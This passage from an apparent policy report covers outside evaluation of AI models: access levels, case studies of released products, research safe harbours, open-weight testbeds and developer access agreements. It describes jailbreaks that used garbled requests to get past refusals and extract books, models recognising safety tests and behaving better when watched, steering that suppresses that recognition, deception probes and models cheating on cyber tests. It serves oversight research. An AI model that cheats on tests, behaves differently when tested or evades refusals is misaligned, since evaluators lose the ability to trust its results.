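The experiments suggest that having a model's weights doesn't help much unless auditors can do something useful with them. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had the weights from the start, but made its breakthrough on Cedar only when it could train the model. A developer could allow such training through an interface, as part of the grey-box access that Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already provide.

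Access to training data may explain why the hidden-objective game and *AuditBench* seem to give conflicting results. Deep access appeared to help in the game, where a successful team had the weights and the training data. In *AuditBench*, the investigator never had the training data, and white-box tools did worse than black-box ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the game used human teams and *AuditBench* used a fairly weak AI agent.

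None of the experiments varied only the amount of time. The blue team's second phase brought 80 extra person-hours as well as permission to train, so some of the team's improvement could have come from the extra time. But another 80 hours of reading transcripts probably wouldn't have exposed Cedar, because the team had found nothing suspicious in its answers. Time seems to have mattered more for Oak, because the team didn't get round to using a method that would probably have worked.

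The case for deeper access is strongest when a model or its developer may be hiding something that ordinary outputs don't reveal. Even then, fine-tuning has produced clearer results than reading activations, which detected familiar kinds of lies well but new kinds poorly. To study how a system treats different groups of people, auditors would probably gain more from a larger sample of its decisions than from deeper access.

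A better experiment would give some auditors only an interface, some the weights, some the training data, and some both the weights and the training data, and give everyone the same number of hours. It would need many models and many auditors in each group. AI investigators could make this affordable, but researchers would still have to check whether human auditors benefit from the same kinds of access.

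## What testing of released models has caught and what it cannot reach

Unaffiliated testers have to wait until a developer releases a model, and they usually test it through the same website or API as paying customers. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show what outsiders have found in released products and how much they still had to take on trust.

### Checking what a company claims

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which the next-best model had solved 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, published its own result on 18 April. According to Candid.Technology, Epoch found that the released model solved only about 10%.

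Both scores may be right. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the higher one came from internal tests in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each answer. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI attributed the lower score to tuning the released version for speed. Epoch added that it had run the test differently and used a newer version of FrontierMath. An evaluator with early access to the December version could have measured it perfectly and still misled customers about the model they would get in April.

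Epoch isn't strictly an unaffiliated tester, because OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, although it had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch kept a separate set of problems private so that independent testing would still be possible.

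Outsiders can also test whether a product is safe to rely on. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on symptoms, on 7 January 2026. On 23 February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published what they described as its first independent evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 medical cases and gave the product 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. For each version, the product had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

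In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the product chose too low a level and advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also handled suicidal thoughts inconsistently. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the responses when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case.

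The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks because the 64 responses came from only four cases. These covered worsening asthma, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an extra check on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the product made no such errors in 128 responses.

OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how the product works in practice. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, a spokesperson said the product is meant for continuing conversations in which people can ask further questions and add details. The company said it was keeping availability limited while it worked on safety and reliability.

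Another group of outsiders then examined the test itself. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, pointed out that the original study had required a single letter from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. They ran their own test of five general-purpose models, using an asthma emergency. When they required a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they let the models answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

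Their second experiment had a different result. When they ran the original cases through six models, the models chose too low a level of care for the four emergencies in 17% of responses with the original format, but in 50% with free text. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the researchers had to score as one level below the emergency department. Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to check something and seek emergency care depending on the result, which a single-message test can't follow up.

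Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. Their results therefore don't show that the product is safe, but they do make the original study's headline figure hard to interpret. That study showed that ChatGPT Health sometimes told people with dangerous asthma to wait a day or two, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

Tests of general-purpose chatbots have since produced lower figures on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

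This kind of correction is an advantage of public testing. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their cases and results, so people who doubted the 52% figure could look for its causes. When a developer redacts the reasoning in an embedded evaluator's report, outsiders can't do the same.

### Finding out what went into a model

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a model's training data without seeing the data itself. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four commercial models to reproduce books through ordinary developer interfaces, which did not provide word probabilities. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more.

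Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many garbled versions of the request, with letters swapped or words out of order, until one worked. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Garbled requests needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost |
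|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these results are not a ranking of the models. In most of their attempts on copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less of the book.

The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, to rule out prose that was merely similar. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had gathered the training data, and none of the four models could continue it. The long matches are therefore very hard to explain unless the models had trained on the text. These findings could matter in court, because the judges in two American copyright cases noted that the plaintiffs lacked compelling evidence that models could reproduce their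 books.

The method can show that a model trained on a text but cannot rule it out. None of the models could continue *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that has circulated in a well-known collection of training texts. They may never have trained on it, or may have trained on it without memorising it. A developer could find out by checking its records.

On 9 September 2025, the researchers told all four companies what they had found and gave them 90 days before publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, though it may simply have been retiring an old model. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

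### Harm and faults that appear in use

On 29 December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users could have it remove people's clothes. Grok posted the images publicly, so analysts could study them without access to the model.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It used AI to help classify them and judged 65% to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This implies a total of about three million. The New York Times (2026) estimated, more conservatively, that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If the nonprofit's sample was random, the sampling error is less than one percentage point, so most of the uncertainty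 is about what counts as sexualised. The nonprofit also estimated that almost 25,000 of the images contained children, according to Newswav.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. The Times published its count on 22 January, so the count can't have prompted those measures. Several governments had already opened investigations because of the images themselves. The analysts established how widespread the harm had been.

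In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing over 234,000 tool calls, the actions the tool takes on a computer. Hers was one of several detailed analyses that added momentum to the complaints in early April, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). She had no special access to the model, but records of ordinary work gave her far more material than most formal tests produce.

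Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program appear frozen. It had also added an instruction that affected how much the model wrote and introduced a bug in how the product stored information. Anthropic fixed all three by 20 April and reset its subscribers' usage limits.

Users were right that something had changed, but they could hardly have worked out the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. Neither the weights nor the API that developers use to reach the model directly had changed, so a careful tester using the API would have found nothing wrong.

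### How soon outsiders found the problems

None of the five cases clearly involves an evaluator with early access who looked for the same problem and missed it. Such evaluators may not have looked, or may have looked and not published the result. The table's entries on whether early access would have helped are therefore judgements.

| Problem | Time until outsiders published | Would early access have helped? |
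|---|---|---|
| o3's lower score | 2 days after release | Only with the version that OpenAI later released |
| Grok's sexualised images | 24 days after the feature began | Yes for what Grok would do, no for how often people would ask |
| ChatGPT Health's advice | 47 days after launch | Yes, with the same cases |
| Claude Code's decline | About a month after the first change | No, because Anthropic made the changes later |
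| Memorised books | About 9 months for GPT-4.1 and 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, and training data would have made it easier |

Early access would have been most valuable for ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's own health benchmark included emergency triage, but a few dozen extra cases written by outside doctors could have revealed the asthma problem before the launch. For the memorised books, 90 days of the delay occurred because the researchers chose to warn the companies first.

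Claude Code's faults are the clearest case for continued outside testing, because they came from the kind of later change that Brundage and colleagues warned about. An embedded evaluator could have seen the changes in Anthropic's records, but would have found the faults only if someone had thought to check whether the changes made the product worse.

### What a public interface hides

All five findings concern how products behaved, and most were visible in ordinary outputs. Outsiders are much less likely to find problems that do not show up in a product's behavior.

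Evaluators who only have access to public models can't test a model before its developer releases it. For example, OpenAI announced o3's results about four months before it released the full model. Tests of public models also did not show the faster progress that thezvi inferred from METR's data on Anthropic's internal models.

For the same reason, testing released models cannot catch harm that models cause before release. OpenAI's customers could not have tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although Hugging Face could observe the attack on its own servers.

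Many commercial products also hide the model's reasoning or show users only a summary. Ramaswamy and colleagues had to rely on the explanations that ChatGPT Health gave with its answers. In one asthma case, the explanation mentioned a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign and then played it down. The researchers took this as evidence of how the error arose, though such explanations are unreliable. Fraile Navarro and other colleagues used open-weight models to investigate what happens inside a model when it has to answer with a letter. They found that features related to medicine were active while the models processed the case but inactive when they produced the letter.

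Filters and refusals can also hide what a model would otherwise have written. GPT-4.1 refused to continue the Harry Potter book at the end of the first chapter, so the 4% that Ahmed and colleagues recovered is a minimum, and the model might have memorised much more. An evaluator with access to a helpful-only version and no filters could have found out.

Products also change while people are studying them, so Ahmed and colleagues kept their experiments to about a month, and Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that their results describe ChatGPT Health at one point in time. If a repeated test gives a different result, the first tester may have made a mistake or the developer may have changed the product. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, say that researchers need continuing access to a fixed version, which developers of closed models rarely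 guarantee.

Finally, outsiders can't see a product's responses to other users unless those responses are public. They could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly, but ChatGPT Health's conversations are private, so no outsider knows how many people with asthma it has advised to wait.

### Terms of service and closed accounts

Unaffiliated testers can publish without a developer's approval, but they need an account to run their tests. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that the terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the research that had exposed those systems' flaws. The terms banned jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, such as the garbled requests that Ahmed and colleagues later sent to Claude and GPT-4.1.

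Companies didn't always enforce these rules, and Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But they also report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could closely copy existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in fees and may struggle to open a new account because the company has blocked their bank card and email address.

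Lawsuits are a less common but more serious danger. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You". In the United States, a company might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

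These threats can affect research even if companies rarely act on them. Longpre and colleagues and the researchers they spoke to described people who picked safer topics, such as mild attacks on text models, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence is informal, and Longpre and colleagues point out that it leaves out anyone too worried to do the research at all. The five cases above have the same limitation because they are all published studies.

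### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises, as did the researchers' open letter of March 2024. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and to waive any terms that forbid their research. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would try not to suspend their accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

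In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), protect people's privacy and avoid harming users. Ahmed and colleagues did much the same when they gave the four companies 90 days' notice.

The definition of good faith is central to the proposal. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for research on traditional security flaws, such as those that let attackers break into accounts, but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that this leaves a company free to punish research it dislikes.

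Criminals might claim to be researchers to gain the protection. The paper argues that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer could judge afterwards, so someone who misused the model or ignored the rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking for help with a dangerous virus has to decide at once whether to cut them off.

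Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or companies could run an appeals process with published criteria, preferably with independent reviewers. Once in place, advance approval would be quicker for researchers. But if the company chose which universities and nonprofits took part, it could leave out its critics, and testers would again depend on the company's goodwill.

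A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. In some countries, it is illegal to make a model produce certain images, even to test its safeguards. Before the scandal, a researcher could have committed a crime by testing whether Grok would undress children in images. Longpre and colleagues want governments to deal with such cases, through legislation if necessary.

### Which developers have adopted it

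In the best-documented change, OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and then extended its safe harbour beyond traditional security to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought it was still unclear which activities were covered. According to Stanford HAI's summary of their review, none of the seven leading developers they examined offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers.

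A year later, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) said that independent evaluation still lacked legal protection, and offered wording that developers could copy into their policies. It also said that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer when it affects many. Legal protection wouldn't solve this, so the paper proposed a standard report form and a central body to pass reports on.

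In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that let outsiders report security flaws to companies, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim, and can advertise their participation on their HackerOne profiles, CyberScoop reported.

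This gives developers a ready-made version of the legal safe harbour, but as of late 2026 there is no clear evidence that any frontier developer has accepted both of the promises Longpre and colleagues asked for. OpenAI's partial extension in 2024 remains the strongest example.

Some researchers test models that they can run on their own computers, so they don't need an account that the developer could close. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were popular for this reason. Even so, the Llama 2 licence said that users would lose their rights to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual-property lawsuits.

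## Open-weight models as testbeds that need no permission

Researchers who download a model's weights get white-box access that an account ban can't take away. The developer also can't change the model partway through a study or hold back the researchers' results. Unaffiliated testers can therefore examine a model both deeply and independently, but that model is usually weaker than the ones people worry about most, because the developers of the most capable models keep their weights private.

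### From a download to a published result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an open-weight model behaves better when it recognises a test. The study might go like this:

1. The researcher downloads the weights and records a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. They also record their instructions and settings, since these affect the model's answers.
2. They run the model on texts from tests and on real conversations, and save its activations. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v = mean(a | test) − mean(a | real use), where a stands for the activations at one layer. If the activations for a new text lie far along v, the model is probably treating that text as a test.
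3. They steer the model, which means changing its activations while it answers: a′ = a + αc. Here c is v rescaled to the usual size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α should suppress the recognition, and the researcher checks whether the model then behaves worse.
4. They fine-tune a copy to check the method on a case where they know the answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, the coding style that the model used only in tests was to add type hints, labels in Python code that say what kind of data a variable holds.
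5. They publish the code, the texts and the checksum, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the study.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applied this kind of steering to six open-weight models with between 7 billion and 49 billion parameters.

The choice of texts in step 2 matters because if the tests are mostly about crime and the conversations mostly about cooking, v may reflect the subject and have little to do with testing. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) avoided this problem when studying Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers gave the model the same scientific problem with different instructions about how to reason, then subtracted the resulting activations, so the content of the problem largely cancelled out.

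Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, and each passes on 7,168 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). That makes 437,248 activations per token, or almost 0.9 GB for a 1,000-token answer at two bytes each. Commercial interfaces don't normally provide any of these activations.

A downloaded model also stays the same for as long as anyone keeps the files. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that providers can't change or withdraw an open model once it is in use. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health had no guarantee that it would stay the same. Researchers lose some of this benefit if they pay another company to host the model, because the host may run a degraded version.

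### What a download leaves out

Researchers can learn little from the weights about how a developer made the model. For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, the European Open Source AI Index found the final weights and a technical paper, but no training code and no weights for the base model, which is the model before the developer teaches it to follow instructions. Without the base model's weights, a researcher can't easily tell whether a behaviour came from the original training or was added later. They would also need the training data to search for documents that might have caused it.

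Fully open projects are an exception. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models, so a researcher can find when in training a behaviour appeared. But these models have only 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and are much less capable than the leading open-weight models.

Developers usually keep some of their test material private too. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI did not release those versions, so outsiders who want to check its tests have to fine-tune their own.

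Downloaded weights also don't include the filters around a commercial product. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's next model both on Moonshot's own hosted service with its filter on and as published weights run on another company's computers with no filter. This is a sensible way to study both the model and the product, but the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so a difference in results couldn't be attributed to the filter alone.

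### The hardware for a trillion parameters

Downloading a large model is free, but running it requires a lot of memory. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB if each parameter takes up one byte. A common type of server has eight accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total. That leaves about 128 GB for everything else, including data about the text the model has already processed, so long documents or several conversations at once may not fit.

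Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

The table shows how the requirement changes with model size and bytes per parameter. The number of accelerators covers only the memory listed, with no allowance for overhead.

| Task | Memory | Accelerators with 141 GB |
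|---|---|---|
| Run one trillion parameters at half a byte each | 500 GB | 4 |
| Run one trillion parameters at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| Run Kimi K3 from its published files | 1,560 GB | 12 |
| Run one trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 15 |
| Retrain all one trillion parameters at 16 bytes each | 16,000 GB | 114 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Forkast puts the download at about 1.56 TB, which is about 4.5 bits per parameter. Even compressed this way, the model is too large for one eight-accelerator server.

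Retraining takes far more memory because a standard method stores several extra numbers for each parameter, such as ones that track how it has been changing. Researchers can avoid most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a block of 7,168 by 7,168 weights, an addition of a typical size (rank 16) has 229,376 adjustable numbers, less than half a percent of the original 51 million. Researchers still have to hold the frozen model in memory, so they would probably need more than one server for a model with a trillion parameters.

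At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per accelerator, a server with eight of them costs $2,400 for 100 hours. A university group with a modest grant could afford that, and so could a few hobbyists. Retraining the whole model on fifteen such servers for the same time would cost $36,000, not counting failed attempts. Government institutes and well-funded nonprofits could pay for this regularly, but most academics couldn't. Someone with one accelerator can still study gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 120 GB of memory at one byte per parameter.

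Researchers who rent hardware depend on a supplier, and by Adan and colleagues' standard they don't fully control their resources. But they can usually switch to another supplier, whereas only Anthropic can grant access to Claude's weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap averaged 8 points on this index (90% confidence interval of 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

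The estimated lag depends on when an open model counts as having caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. If the open model beat an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. This rule is generous to open models. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate would increase the estimated lag to six months.

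Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that poor hosting may artificially lower open models' scores on private benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute studied hacking skills in July 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that its tests covered only cyber abilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", so a model that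 is four months behind at hacking could be much further behind at biology or deception, or not behind at all.

Other estimates are less favourable to open models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Because these estimates use different tests and rules, the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

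Measuring the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones can require a developer's help. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. A tester without the developers' help would have to use the public versions. Because those may refuse to help with an attack, the tester might wrongly conclude that the open model had nearly caught up.

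Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a behaviour that depends on the newest abilities may appear first in a closed model, and unaffiliated researchers may have to wait months to examine it in an open one. These researchers also depend on developers continuing to publish weights. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface.

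### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how fine-tuning can produce evidence about a model's worst-case risks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that testing an open model as released wouldn't be enough, because criminals could retrain it. For biology, they let the model browse the web and rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to break into a practice system and find hidden text.

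The retrained models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI was testing its own product, but it published the weights, so anyone could challenge the result. If an outsider trained gpt-oss to be much more dangerous, that would show that OpenAI had underestimated the risk. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence about the risk, because OpenAI used what it called its "field-leading training stack" and few others have comparable tools.

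The result also may not hold for newer open models. Epoch AI gave gpt-oss-120b a score of about 141 on its index and Kimi K2.6 about 152, a larger gap than the 8 points that separated the best open and closed models. To find out whether the result holds, someone would have to repeat the retraining on each major release.

### Suppressing test recognition in GLM-5

Anthropic's steering experiments are harder for outsiders to check because they require access to the activations of closed models. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model had become more aware of tests later in training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic derived steering directions partly from paired texts, such as one that described a scenario as fiction and one that described it as real. Steering with these directions made the model remark less often that it was being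 tested.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later tried Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5, using a fictional scenario in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, as gentic.news reported. They also found that control directions made from pairs of texts unrelated to AI safety could change the model's behaviour as much as the directions meant to suppress test recognition.

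When a model misbehaves more after steering, researchers want to conclude that it had been behaving well because it recognised the test. But if an unrelated direction has an equally large effect, the model may simply be reacting to the disturbance. The outlet called this a "critical methodological flaw", which overstates a result from one model and one scenario, but the result is a good reason to include such controls in every study of this kind.

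For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used random changes as its control, and their smaller effects suggest that disturbing the model wasn't enough to explain the result. The GLM-5 controls may be a harder test because they used directions made from two meaningful texts, which, unlike random directions, probably correspond to ideas the model uses. Using the same kind of control on Mythos would help show whether the two models differ, but only Anthropic, or an evaluator it gives access to the model, could do that.

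*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness could change whether models complied with harmful requests. The researchers worked on open-weight models, including some from DeepSeek's R1 family, because steering requires white-box access.

### Whether results carry over to closed models

Researchers can't use the GLM-5 study to estimate how often Claude behaves better because it recognises a test. This is the main weakness of open-weight research as a substitute for access to closed models. How serious it is depends on whether researchers want to transfer a method, an attack or a finding about behaviour.

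There is fairly good evidence that methods can transfer between large open models. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, chose its training settings on a Qwen model and then used them on Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. It tested four probe designs on each model, and the chosen settings ranked first or second among the 16 or 32 options in seven of the eight cases. The best probe on Kimi K3 had an AUROC of 0.999 on data held back from training. The researchers still had to train new probes on each model's activations, so monitoring a closed model this way would require access to its activations.

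Attacks developed on open-weight models can also work on closed ones, as some did on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Anyone with an account can check this by trying the attack on the closed model. Most white-box findings can't be checked this way, so there is more evidence about whether attacks transfer than about whether findings on a model's internals do.

Behaviour varies a lot even between open models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a Neo Research study of how often models recognised a test scenario and adjusted their responses. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, so testing only DeepSeek's model would have led evaluators to badly underestimate this behaviour in Kimi. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, which suggests that results from open models might understate the behaviour in more capable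 closed ones.

An open model that matches a closed model's abilities won't necessarily behave like it. When the UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cyber tests, it found that every model it analysed had tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to. It concluded that how developers train their models greatly affects cheating. Since developers keep much of that training secret, outsiders have little basis for choosing the open model that most resembles a particular closed one.

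A few researchers have looked for the same effect in both closed and open-weight models. *Steering Awareness* (2025) cites experiments in which Lindsey inserted directions into the activations of commercial Claude models and found that the models could detect them, but not reliably. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then replicated this work on open-weight models. This suggests that the ability isn't peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's training, although it doesn't show that the open models work the same way internally.

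In that case, and in the work on test recognition, researchers with access to a closed model reported an effect and others then looked for it in open models. Evaluators would often need to reason in the opposite direction, from open models to a closed one they can't examine. They could test part of that inference without anyone's permission. For example, if suppressing test recognition makes several open models behave worse, evaluators could predict that a closed model will behave worse in a realistic test than in an obvious one, and run both tests through an ordinary account. If the prediction failed, the open models would be a poor guide to that closed model. If it succeeded, evaluators would have some evidence that the behaviour carries over, but they would still need access to the closed model's activations to check that the cause is the same.

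## What access agreements let evaluators see and publish

A closed model's activations, training records and internal tests are on its developer's computers, so evaluators have to negotiate access to them. The terms they get vary widely, even between evaluators working at the same company. The table lists five arrangements from 2026.

| Term | METR's four-company pilot | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
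|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One-month window | Six days on site | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Models and checkpoints | Most capable internal models | No queries to the main model | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have, without the architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased | A handful of models, at least one internal-only |
| Training data and other records | Information on AI use and monitoring | Agents' transcripts | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have | Relevant training data, monitoring records | Transcripts of training and test runs |
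| Staff contact | Staff working on the pilot | A main technical contact | Staff encouraged to share information | Approved list; others only after telling OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI approves |
| Payment | None | None to METR | None | Apollo usually charges a market rate | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
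| Publication approval | None | OpenAI commented on the report | None | OpenAI says it doesn't seek it | None, but no results on internal-only models |
| Disclosing a redaction | At METR's discretion | Yes | Yes, and METR can dispute it | Apollo can explain the effect | Yes, if it affected the conclusions |

### Testing before release

Until 2026, the usual agreement let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. Later that year, outsiders used their own methods to test GPT-5 for deception, hacking skills and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things.

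The public learned about much of this work from OpenAI's own system cards. OpenAI told the institute that it reported outsiders' findings there "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant. METR also published its own reports, but it has since said that some companies required it to submit certain reports for review and approval, so those companies could have blocked a report altogether.

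Some agreements covered documents instead of tests. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR used additional non-public materials from Anthropic and information from an earlier review. Such an agreement lets an evaluator say whether the developer's argument is sound, but gives it little chance to find problems the developer missed.

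### The four-company pilot

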